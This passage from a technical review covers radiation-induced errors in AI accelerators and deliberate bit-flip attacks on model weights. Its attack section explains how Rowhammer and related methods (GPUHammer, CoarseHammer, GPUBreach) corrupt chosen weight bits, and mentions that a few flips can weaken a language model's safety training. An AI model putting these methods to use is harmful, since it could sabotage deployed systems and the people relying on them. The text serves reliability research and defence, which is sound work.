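A corrupted bias in the last layer could have caused the repeated "bird", much as a single flipped bias made the U-Net assign one class to every pixel. A stuck adder or a stream of instructions that skipped some layers could also have caused it. Memon and colleagues could not tell these three causes apart because they had kept only the winning class and not the scores. Other causes don't fit the result. A frozen output would have repeated the last correct answer, "dog". If all the scores had become zero, the software would have picked the first class on its list, "aeroplane". The accelerator can't simply have been reprocessing an old photograph, because none of them contained a bird.

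They also don't know how long the error would have lasted. The scheduled reload ended the block after the 39 wrong answers, which spanned about 0.9 seconds, and the next block failed to complete. If the same damage caused that failure, the damage was somewhere the reload did not rewrite, which would rule out all three explanations.

Two silent corruptions are too few to estimate a useful rate. With the wide beam, which covered the main chip, the DRAM and some of the surrounding board, the 95 per cent interval for the cross section of silent corruption runs from 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², a factor of 30. Answers survive from only 62 of the 92 blocks that the team started, and 29 of the 30 missing records are from the two higher energies, where both corruptions occurred.

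All nine events, seven interruptions and two corruptions, occurred under the wide beam. None occurred under a narrower beam centred on the main chip, which suggests that the DRAM or other parts of the board contributed. However, the team did both narrow-beam runs first, so the board had accumulated more dose by the time the wide-beam runs began, and it tested 58 MeV only with the wide beam. Three interruptions occurred at the two energies tested with both beams. If beam width made no difference, the probability that all three would occur under the wide beam is 1.6 per cent, but other readings of ambiguous log entries raise it to as much as 46 per cent.

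Earlier tests make it less likely that the silent errors were peculiar to this board. Memon and colleagues summarise a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues of a similar Linux-managed board. Of 5,985 runs, 46 gave the wrong class, 2,886 gave the right class with altered scores, and 89 crashed. A checker that looked only at the class, like the one in Kraków, would have missed 98 per cent of the corrupted outputs. Memon and colleagues also cite a neutron test of a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer, in which output errors persisted when the main memory was in the beam. Frequent resets can hide such persistence. If the software in Kraków had reloaded the accelerator after every photograph, there might have been one wrong "bird" instead of 39.

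### Surviving the dose and computing correctly

Google has tested a much larger chip, its recent Trillium TPU. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes clusters of satellites that would work together as a data centre. To see whether ordinary data-centre chips could survive in orbit, the team exposed Trillium to a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran at full power.

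They measured the exposure in rads, a unit of the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram. They expect chips in the planned low orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. Trillium's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM in the same package as the processor, began to show irregularities only at 2,000 rad. The team saw no permanent failure from accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad, the most that any one chip received. Beals called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard" in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), the blog post announcing the project.

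That judgement concerns accumulated damage. The paper also reports how often single particles made the chip compute something wrong, which Beals did not mention. The last column of the table divides the expected 150 rad a year by the measured dose per event.

| Event | Dose per event (rad) | Events per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption of a model's output | 14.4 to 20 | 7.5 to 10 |
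| Uncorrectable error in high-bandwidth memory | 44 | 3.4 |
| Crash originating in the host computer's memory | 400 | 0.4 |
| Crash originating in the host computer's processor | 450 | 0.3 |
| Crash originating in the TPU | 5,000 | 0.03 |

Each chip would therefore silently corrupt a result about nine times a year, far more often than it would crash. The team attributes these errors mainly to the arithmetic logic and on-chip SRAM, because the memory's ECC raised no alarm when wrong data appeared. They estimate about one failure per three million inferences and consider this rate probably acceptable for inference, but the effect on training needs more study.

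The figure of one in three million assumes that the chip does one inference per second and that each error spoils only one inference. The second assumption would not hold for an error in a stored weight. A chip that did 100 inferences per second would have the same nine errors a year, so its error rate per inference would be a hundred times lower.

Nine errors a year is about a million FIT, or 2,000 times the rate of detected incidents in ByteDance's GPUs on the ground. The true gap is probably smaller, because the beam test compared outputs with known answers, while ByteDance's detector checked only selected calculations. A cluster of 10,000 such chips in orbit would have a silent error about every six minutes. The estimate is based only on protons, so it does not directly include errors that the heavier ions in cosmic rays would add.

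NASA found a similar contrast between survival and correct output in a smaller chip. *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 test of an accelerator that draws 10 to 12 watts. The team exposed it to 200 MeV protons while it ran YOLOv5, a model that finds and labels objects, on five photographs. The protons did no permanent damage, although the team notes that a true survival test would need heavy ions. Only 17 of the 126 valid runs were free of errors. In 33 runs, the card stopped communicating with its host. In 72, the confidence scores or the boxes around objects changed but the labels stayed correct. In the remaining four, the model mislabelled, missed or invented objects, and in one of these it labelled two birds as both "bird" and "hot dog".

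Most wrong outputs disappeared at the next inference, probably because the chip kept fetching model data from external memory, which was outside the beam. But in eight runs, the errors persisted after the host resent the model, and only a power cycle cleared them. These persistent errors were more often serious. Three of the eight runs had wrong detections, compared with one of the 68 runs in which all the errors were temporary. In flight, particles would also strike the external memory, so persistent errors could be more common than in the beam tests.

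These numbers can't be converted to a rate in orbit because they count runs, which differed in length and beam intensity, and Roffe and colleagues give no cross sections.

### Patches of wrong values

Beam tests also show what a realistic injected fault should look like. Most injection studies change one bit of one value. But when Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions in *Thinking Inside the Box*, faults corrupted whole rectangular patches of a layer's output. Their tests were equivalent to 104 million years of natural exposure on Earth and more than 1,000 years of a space mission.

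Rectangular patterns of errors are plausible given how a TPU multiplies matrices. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. In a common arrangement, each unit holds one weight while inputs travel along the rows and running sums travel down the columns. A wrong weight corrupts every sum that passes through its unit, which changes a stretch of one output column. A wrong input corrupts one sum in each column it reaches, which changes part of an output row. A fault in a circuit that serves several rows or columns can corrupt a whole block. In a slide deck on fault propagation, Rech (2024) shows that a GPU's cores also depend on shared parts, such as the scheduler that assigns their work.

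Coelho, Sadati and colleagues used what they saw in the beam to build TPU-FI, a program that injects faults in software. On average, its predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results, which is close enough to compare designs without booking a beam for each one. The team used it for six million injections. Fully connected and convolutional layers were more vulnerable than other types. But the team tuned the program with beam data from TPUs, so its accuracy for TPUs is weak evidence of how accurate it would be for a different kind of chip.

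Errors that affect several values occur in GPUs too. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports neutron tests in which ECC cut the overall error rate about tenfold but did not reduce the critical errors or multi-value errors that came from parts of the GPU without ECC.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, which gives finer detail than any beam test allows. They held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. They collected about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing about 600 million wrong values. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and 1 per cent were infinities or NaNs. In the other 48 per cent, some of the bits had flipped. Fewer than 40 per cent of these had exactly one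 flipped bit, so single-bit errors made up less than a fifth of all wrong values.

Flips were also less common in the exponent than in the fraction. A study that flips bits at random gives the top exponent bit the same chance as any other, so it may produce too many enormous values. It may also underestimate how many values go wrong together, because faults in the simulated GPU's control logic often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of the output of one of its main processing blocks. Random single flips could therefore make faults look more or less harmful than they are, and small test programs cannot show which effect is larger in a complete model.

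Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects like those caused by wear or manufacturing, whereas most particle strikes cause brief upsets. They argue that the error patterns depend mainly on how the circuit is connected, so other local defects should produce similar ones. The large share of zeros may partly reflect the set-up, because the output memory initially contained zeros, which remained when a fault prevented a result from being written. In a real program, old data might remain instead.

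Single bit flips are still a reasonable model for weights stored in memory, where most upsets change only one bit, but researchers can use measured faults instead of assumed ones. *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors* describes a program that injects faults into an image model using event rates and error types from radiation tests of a DRAM chip.

### Finding the part that failed

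Jonckers and colleagues point out that beam tests represent real conditions better than simulation but reveal little about how a fault spreads, because engineers can't observe most of the signals inside a chip. After the test in Kraków, for example, nobody could say whether the "bird" error began in the DRAM, the programmable logic or the processor. NASA's team likewise could not tell whether the SAKURA-I card lost contact because of its communication circuits or because the whole system hung.

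Narrowing the beam helps, but a particle may still hit any part of the main chip, so some teams combine beams with simulation. Blower and Rech (2021) used neutron tests and fault injection to estimate how much each part of an edge AI chip contributed to its errors, and found that the vast majority of single-bit flips had no appreciable effect on the output. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, use neutron and proton beams, hardware simulation and software injection to trace wrong predictions by TPUs to the hardware faults that cause them.

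The high intensity of a beam can also cause failures that would be very unlikely in service. In the wide beam in Kraków, an event occurred every 2 to 13 minutes on average, depending on the energy, and Linux needed about a minute to start. Memon and colleagues therefore suspect that the repeated boot failures may have happened because new upsets kept interrupting the restart. If so, the board could have recovered once the beam was switched off, without the power cycle. In orbit, upsets are normally rare enough that a restart would almost always finish before the next one.

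## Deliberate corruption of weights by an attacker

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes chosen bits of a trained model's weights to make the model fail, either on all inputs or only on certain ones. Unlike radiation, which strikes bits regardless of their importance, an attacker can target the important ones.

A bit-flip attack changes the weights stored in a device, so they no longer match the developer's copy and the model gets ordinary inputs wrong. Several other attacks on AI systems do not change the stored weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to mislead a working model, while jamming or spoofing feeds a sensor noise or false signals. In either case, the model works normally again once the bad input stops. Poisoned training data leads to bad weights, but the training run itself produces them, so they match the developer's copy.

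### How an attacker can reach the weights

The most studied attack, Rowhammer, exploits the fact that opening a row of DRAM cells to read it slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program opens the same rows thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip, even if it holds another program's data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones.

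A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the model, but needs only an ordinary user account. Memory cells vulnerable to Rowhammer are sparse, and their locations differ from chip to chip, so the attacker must find some and get the model's weights placed on them.

An attacker can interfere with the voltage or clock so that signals in a circuit arrive too late, as in an undervolted device. This usually requires physical access to the board, although administrator rights are enough on processors that let software adjust the voltage. The attacker can control when the fault occurs more easily than which bit it affects, so the likely result is a wrong calculation or a skipped instruction. A laser can target individual cells in on-chip memory, but only if the attacker has the chip and can expose the silicon.

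Tampering with the model file or an update is simpler than flipping bits in DRAM with Rowhammer. Anyone who can write to the device's storage, the update server or the developer's systems can change as many weights as they like, and the changes survive a restart, unlike Rowhammer flips. An attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model to break it this way, but making a subtle change requires the weights and some data to test them on.

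An attacker who captures a device, such as a crashed drone or a roadside camera, may be able to read out its weights, alter them and return the device to use. The attacker could also use the weights to plan an attack on other devices that run the same model. A satellite in orbit is out of physical reach, so an attacker would have to go through its radio link or ground systems.

Attackers often don't need to steal a model's weights to corrupt them. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, assume the attacker knows the weights, partly because many services run publicly available models. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who picks a bit using a known language model, then flips the corresponding bit in an image-and-text model built on it, without seeing that model's weights.

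### Why choosing the bits matters

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes an attack on an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights take up 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits reduced the model's accuracy by less than 1 per cent, while flipping just 13 chosen bits reduced it from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 classes.

The two results are compatible because a random test estimates the average damage over all sets of k bits, while an attacker looks for the set that does the most damage. There are about 6 × 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million. Even if many of these sets would ruin the model, a test with a billion random samples could easily miss them all. For the same reason, a failure rate measured with a particle beam gives no upper bound on the damage an attacker can do.

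Training a network involves calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Rakin and colleagues found their 13 bits by using the same calculations to look for changes that increase the error. Their attack tries flipping the most promising bit in each layer, keeps the flip that increases the error most and repeats the search on the damaged model. They needed only 256 sample images, which did not need correct labels because the team could use the undamaged model's answers as the reference.

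Even random errors occasionally hit a critical bit. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which three bits in every 10,000 were wrong. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them (5.2 per cent) its ability to predict text collapsed. In some of these, one of the flipped bits alone was enough to cause the collapse. An average over the 500 trials would show moderate damage, which hardly any single trial had.

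### From calculated flips to working attacks

In 2019, many researchers still expected networks to degrade gradually as errors accumulated. Hong, Frigo and colleagues tested this on 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019). For eight small models, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn. For the five largest, they sampled 20,000 parameters from each model and flipped only the top exponent bit. They called a parameter vulnerable if a single flip could cut the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In nearly all the models, 40 to 51 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable.

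The vulnerable share of weights is close to half largely because ReLU hides the effect of most negative weights that become enormous. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one small model with an activation function that lets negative values through, the share rose to 99 per cent. In another test, using 8-bit and one-bit weights reduced the share to 1 or 2 per cent. Compressed models therefore seemed fairly safe until Rakin and colleagues showed that several flips together could damage them.

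Rakin and colleagues only calculated the effect of their flips, but Yao and colleagues produced such flips in a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. They first recorded which memory cells could flip, then searched for damaging weight bits that they could place in those cells. This restriction made the attack harder, and ResNet-18 took 24 flips. Even so, 2 to 24 flips reduced all 12 models to about the accuracy of guessing, and the hammering took less than ten minutes.

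The flips had to be precise, because extra, unplanned ones reduced the damage. The computer's memory was also unusually easy to attack, with about 600,000 weak cells. When the team limited the attack to one in a thousand of these cells, it still ruined two of four models but fell short on the other two.

The damaged models in these experiments put nearly every image in the same class. Yao and colleagues could choose the class, and by flipping 18 bits they made one model assign 99.63 per cent of test images to it. The proton-irradiated board in Kraków also gave the same answer repeatedly, so an operator who sees only the answers may not be able to tell an attack from a particle strike.

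Lin and colleagues showed in 2025 that Rowhammer works on NVIDIA GPUs. On an A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, they found eight bits they could flip. They used four of these to attack image classifiers with FP16 weights, moving each model's data in memory up to 50 times so that the flip hit a different weight at each attempt. Two of the four fell on a weight's top exponent bit, where a single flip cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent. Attacks with these two bits usually succeeded within eight attempts. The other two hit fraction bits and changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

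The attacker didn't need to know the weights, but three conditions made the attack easier. Attacker and victim shared the GPU, ECC was off, and the memory manager promptly gave the victim whatever memory the attacker had just released. The tests produced no bit flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop's RTX 3080. NVIDIA likewise says, in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the risk depends on the memory chip, the platform and the settings.

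A newer attack, CoarseHammer, requires neither knowledge of the weights nor precise flips. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, aimed it at the few values that compressed models keep at high precision, mainly 32-bit biases in image models and normalisation weights in language models. If s is the scale of a 32-bit integer bias, flipping bit k changes the bias by s × 2ᵏ, whatever its previous value. Flipping a high bit pushes a whole channel of the layer to its limit for every input. The INT8 U-Net was also most vulnerable in its biases, but the flips in that case were random.

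Accepting any bit of these values makes the attack much easier on memory with few weak cells. Suppose the attacker has examined m blocks of memory, each cell is weak with probability p, and the attack requires r particular bits in different blocks. A weak cell must then lie at exactly the right position in each case, and the chance of success is roughly

P = (mp / r)ʳ

Suppose one cell in 100 million is weak in a gigabyte of memory, which contains 262,144 blocks of 4 kilobytes. The chance of flipping one particular bit is then 0.26 per cent, and the chance of flipping 28 particular bits is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. CoarseHammer has many target bits, and the chance of flipping at least one of them is 95 per cent or higher. Memory with so few weak cells is rare, since the best of 40 DDR4 modules in an earlier test had about ten times as many.

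Abumandour and colleagues tested six small image and speech networks and four language models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In simulations where every chosen bit flipped, at least 81.5 per cent of runs on each model left it performing no better than if it always gave the most common answer. The median successful run took 24 flips or fewer. The team then carried out the attack on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and built-in protection against Rowhammer. The last two rows of the table show the results.

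| Experiment | Model and weights | Flips | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, calculated | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yao and colleagues, DDR3 desktop | MobileNet-V2, 8-bit | 2 | 72.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Yao and colleagues, DDR3 desktop | ResNet-50, 8-bit | 23 | 75.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, A6000 GPU | ResNet-50, FP16 | 1 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
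| Abumandour and colleagues, desktop | ResNet-50, 8-bit | about 10 | 96.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 |
| Abumandour and colleagues, desktop | Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | about 66 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so only the drop in accuracy within each row is meaningful. Lin and colleagues reported the worst result of their 50 attempts, while Abumandour and colleagues reported medians. The figure of 66 for Llama is the average number of successful bit flips, which is probably more than the attack needed.

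Retraining a model while it is in use doesn't reliably protect it from an attacker who flips bits in its weights. When Abumandour and colleagues simulated this, up to 40 per cent of the 8-bit weights changed during the attack, but the accuracy of four of the six small networks still fell to chance level in every run. The two larger ones partly recovered between flips, and ResNet-50 fell to chance level in only 44 per cent of runs.

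Compression can also spread one error over many weights, because some formats store short codes from which the computer reconstructs the weights. In a software test on one layer of Llama-3-8B, *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a selected fault changed one weight in the uncompressed model, 70 in a common compressed format and 16.8 million, nearly the whole layer, in a format called Seed-Q. These counts of changed weights don't measure lost accuracy.

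Attacks on language models can have goals other than ruining accuracy. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets models that send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks. It flips bits in the part that chooses between the sub-networks, which makes the model generate text without end. According to the review of earlier work in *TFL* (2026), other attacks produce wrong answers in fluent language, which users are less likely to notice. A few bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training.

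### Defences and their limits

A digital signature lets a device check that a model file is the one the developer released. The developer computes a hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Before loading the model, the device recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Secure boot protects the software that makes this check. Permanent code in the chip verifies the first program to run, which verifies the next, and so on up to the program that loads the model.

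Together, these measures stop a forged file or update unless the attacker has stolen the signing key or altered the model before the developer signed it. An old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the device must also refuse earlier versions. Someone with physical access to the device may be able to disturb its voltage during the signature check and make the processor skip it.

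Signatures do little against Rowhammer, because devices normally check the weight file when they load it, and Rowhammer flips bits later, in memory. Hashing the weights again during operation would reveal the change, but it takes time. A method called HASHTAG saves time by checking only the layers that a search like that of Rakin and colleagues would select. CoarseHammer doesn't use such a search, so it can avoid the layers HASHTAG checks.

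Memory isolation stops Rowhammer between programs by keeping their data physically apart, so that an attacker has no neighbouring rows to disturb. This takes extra memory, an average of 7.2 per cent more in one such system, Citadel. Lin and colleagues note that their attack would also fail on data-centre GPUs that give each customer a separate section of memory or a whole GPU.

Operators can also use a circuit called an IOMMU to restrict which parts of the main memory a GPU can access, which is meant to stop an attack on the GPU from spreading to the rest of the computer. An attack called GPUBreach got past the IOMMU through flaws in the GPU's driver software, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026). In demonstrations, the attackers also cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to zero.

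Refreshing memory more often leaves less time for hammering, but it uses more power and slows the memory down. Most DDR4 modules instead detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. They can track only a limited number of rows, and several teams have bypassed this protection by spreading the accesses over more rows. The DDR5 specification now includes a counter for every row, which requires new hardware. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used these counters.

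After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. The advice covers Jetson boards, the company's small computers for robots and other edge devices, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Some GPUs don't offer it, according to Tom's Hardware. The same report says most of the 25 GPUs tested in 2026 with the A6000's type of memory were vulnerable, while cards with newer types resisted.

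In August 2026, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer published GPUThor, an attack that took full control of the host computer with ECC on. It worked on four NVIDIA workstation cards of the same generation, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. However, Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack partially effective and largely theoretical. ECC still makes an attack harder, but engineers can no longer rely on it alone.

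Changing the model can limit the damage from a bit flip. When Hong and colleagues capped AlexNet's activations at 6, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47 to 3 per cent. In an 8-bit model, however, the hardware already limits each layer's output, and a corrupted bias holds the output at that limit. Adding a common type of range check therefore did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six small networks. One-bit weights raised the average number of attacker-chosen flips needed to ruin a small classifier from 28 to 541, but such models usually keep their biases at high precision.

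Fault-aware training injects errors into a model's weights as it learns, so that the model relies less on any single weight. This helps against errors similar to those injected. But training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of bit flips, so it doesn't guarantee protection against the most damaging set.

Some systems run a second, smaller model alongside the main one and repeat any calculation on which the two disagree. When Abumandour and colleagues attacked both models, the system flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs. These flags were a useful warning, but repeating the calculations with the same damaged weights gave the same wrong answers.

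### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports an attack on a model in a working spacecraft, aircraft or edge device. In the hardware experiments, the researchers set up both the attacking program and its victim. TechSpot reported in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the studies demonstrated attacks and did not survey incidents. An operator could also mistake an attack for a hardware fault, especially if a restart clears the flipped bits and the only trace is a run of wrong answers.

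Rowhammer is less of a threat to a computer that runs only its owner's software, as many flight computers do. Some edge devices, such as phones and shared industrial computers, may run programs from many suppliers. Researchers have used Rowhammer to gain control of mobile devices. Lin and colleagues also cite demonstrations of Rowhammer attacks made over a network and from code in a web page, so attackers don't always have to install a program.

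GPUBreach and GPUThor both give an attacker full control of a computer. With that control, overwriting the entire model is usually simpler than flipping a few bits. Flipping bits makes the most sense for an attacker who has no permission to change the weights or who wants the failure to look accidental. For a satellite or a drone, a forged update is probably a more realistic danger than Rowhammer. Signatures and secure boot protect well against forged updates as long as the signing key stays secret.

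## Protecting weights in memory and storage

Weights are easier to protect than most data because inference never changes them. Engineers can compute check data for them once, before the device leaves the factory, and keep a spare copy that stays valid until the next model update. The most common protection, an error-correcting code (ECC), works for any data in memory, whether or not it changes.

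### How a code finds the wrong bit

Most memory ECC derives from the Hamming code. For four data bits, the code adds three check bits, making seven positions. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) describes the layout, in which the check bits sit at positions 1, 2 and 4 and each covers the positions whose binary form includes its number. Position 6 is 4 + 2, so the check bits at positions 4 and 2 cover it. Each check bit takes the value that makes the number of 1s in its group even.

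| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, bit 6 has flipped. When the memory controller recounts the 1s, it still finds an even number in group 1 but odd numbers in groups 2 and 4. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the wrong bit, and the controller flips that bit back.

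If bit 3 had flipped as well, groups 1 and 4 would be odd, and the controller would flip bit 5, which was right. An eighth bit prevents this by making the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but make some groups odd, so the controller reports an error and changes nothing. Three flips make the total odd again, and the controller often treats them as one flip and flips a fourth bit.

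Memory normally uses words of 64 data bits, which need 8 check bits for the same protection, or 12.5 per cent more memory. Engineers call this arrangement SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. Shorter words need more check bits in proportion to their data. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that protecting each byte separately takes 5 check bits per byte, or 62.5 per cent more memory.

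After a double error, the device has to get the right value from somewhere else. Raji and colleagues propose setting the weight to zero instead, which usually causes only a mild error. In a simulation on LeNet, a small digit classifier, with a tenth of all bits wrong, they report that this raised accuracy by more than 300 per cent compared with ECC alone and increased chip area by 47.5 per cent. Zeroing would be a poor rule for a language model that has one of the critical weights found by Yu and colleagues, since setting such a weight to zero destroys the model.

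Many devices have no ECC on their main memory. It needs support from the processor and the circuit board as well as the memory chip, and Wang and colleagues note that commercial parts often lack it. The latest standard memory chips (DDR5) correct some errors internally, but they don't report the corrections or protect data on its way to the processor. Even where the main memory has full ECC, some caches and many registers have none. ECC also can't detect a wrong weight written by a faulty circuit, because the controller computes check bits that match the wrong weight. Catching such errors requires checks on the computation itself.

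A device without ECC hardware can run an error-correcting code in software. Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, tested this on a small wheeled robot whose network has three sensor inputs and five hidden neurons. They flipped every bit of every weight, first individually and then in groups of neighbouring bits. With codes that correct two adjacent flips, one flip or two adjacent flips caused no failures, except when an INT8 version protected only the top four bits of each weight. Three adjacent flips caused failures again. Decoding made the FP32 network about five times slower, at 13 to 14 milliseconds per run, and slowed the INT8 network by about a quarter. Neither delay mattered because the robot's motors take 750 milliseconds to respond, but a network that processes video would have much less time for decoding.

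### Scrubbing

SECDED can't correct a word once a second bit in it has flipped. To prevent this, the memory controller scrubs the memory by reading every word at intervals, correcting any flipped bit and writing the word back. Ordinary reads aren't enough because a program may leave parts of the memory untouched for a long time.

If each bit flips r times per hour on average and the controller scrubs every T hours, a 72-bit word collects 72rT flips per interval on average. As long as this number is small, the chance of two flips is about half its square:

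P ≈ (72rT)² / 2

For r, Wang and colleagues cite flight records from the satellite JASON-2, whose memory chips had about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ flips per bit per day, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The rate doesn't seem unusual. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO* (2015) reports that the solar observatory SOHO normally logs 0.5 to 1.3 corrected flips a minute in its 2-gigabit recorder. That works out at 3 to 9 × 10⁻⁷ per bit per day.

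A model with 100 megabytes of weights fills 12.5 million 64-bit words. At JASON-2's rate, about 430 bits, including check bits, flip every day.

| Scrubbing interval | Chance of two flips, per word and interval | Uncorrectable words in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | one in about 9 years |
| One day | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one in about 4.5 months |
| One year | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | nearly 1,000 a year |

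Scrubbing daily instead of hourly makes a double flip 576 times as likely in each interval, but there are 1/24 as many intervals, so the number of double flips per year rises 24-fold.

The formula assumes that flips are independent, but one particle can flip several neighbouring cells. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 5 per cent of radiation-induced errors involve several bits. Zebrev, Galimov and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Cell Upset Partitioning for Simulation of Soft Error Rates*, add such strikes to the calculation, assuming that half of all two-cell upsets fall within one word. If 5 per cent of strikes flip two cells, the 100-megabyte model gets about ten uncorrectable words a day. Scrubbing more often doesn't help, because both bits flip at once. In Zebrev and colleagues' model, even perfect scrubbing leaves about half of the double upsets and all of the larger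 ones uncorrected.

Interleaving spreads out the bits of each word so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. A strike on two neighbouring cells then causes a single error in each of two words, and ECC can correct both. SOHO's recorder goes further and puts each bit of a word in a separate chip. This layout makes the estimate of one bad word in nine years much more believable than it would be for memory that stores each word in adjacent cells.

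Storms matter more than the average rate suggests, because with scrubbing the number of double errors rises with the square of the particle flux (*Space environments variability and its impact on total dose*, 2014). A storm that raises the flux tenfold for one day causes as many double errors as 100 quiet days. SOHO scrubs each word every 29 minutes, and its 8-bit error counter has overflowed within 15 seconds during violent storms.

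Scrubbing can't repair a stuck bit. The controller corrects the bit at every read, but if another bit in the same word flips, the controller can't correct the new error. Frequent scrubbing also uses power, so *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) suggests longer scrubbing intervals for missions with limited power.

### Checksums, hashes and golden copies

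A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data. The device stores a checksum for each block of weights, recomputes it at intervals and compares the two values. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a common type of checksum, detects any burst of flips up to 32 bits long and misses heavier random damage about once in four billion cases. It would therefore detect most of the triple flips that SECDED turns into quadruple flips. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the checksums for 100 megabytes of weights take up about 100 kilobytes, or 0.1 per cent.

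An attacker can easily change weights without changing their CRC. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 makes this practically impossible, but it adds 32 bytes (0.8 per cent) to each block and takes more computing time. With either check, an attacker who can overwrite the stored reference value can hide the change, so the device needs to keep reference values in protected memory or, as with signed models, rely on a key the attacker doesn't have.

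Neither method can repair corrupted weights, so the device also needs a golden copy, which is a protected copy of the weights, normally kept in flash. When a block fails its check, the device reloads only that block. A word with two flipped bits then causes a brief interruption instead of a permanent error. The golden copy can decay too, so it needs its own ECC and hashes, and a cautious designer stores two copies in separate chips.

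A device can also reload everything on a schedule without checking for errors first. Engineers do this with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuitry depends on a stored configuration. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) explains that a flipped configuration bit can silently change the accelerator's circuitry until the bit is rewritten. *Formal Analysis* reports that a radiation-hardened memory outside the FPGA usually holds the golden copy.

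The interval between checks limits how long a wrong weight stays in use. If a device checks its weights every T hours and repairs errors at once, that time averages T/2 hours and is at most T hours plus the duration of the check. In the earlier camera example, a flipped weight causes 2,160 wrong answers an hour, so it causes 1,080 on average before an hourly check finds it. With checks every minute, the average is 18 and the maximum is 36.

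Reloading can be too slow to replace ECC. At JASON-2's rate, 100 megabytes of unprotected FP32 weights would have about 380 flips a day, of which about 12 would hit a weight's top exponent bit and could make the weight enormous. If reloading repaired the weights every hour, the model would run with at least one weight corrupted this way for about five hours a day. Reloading every minute would reduce that to about six minutes. SECDED would correct nearly all of these flips when the processor read the weights, before it used the wrong values.

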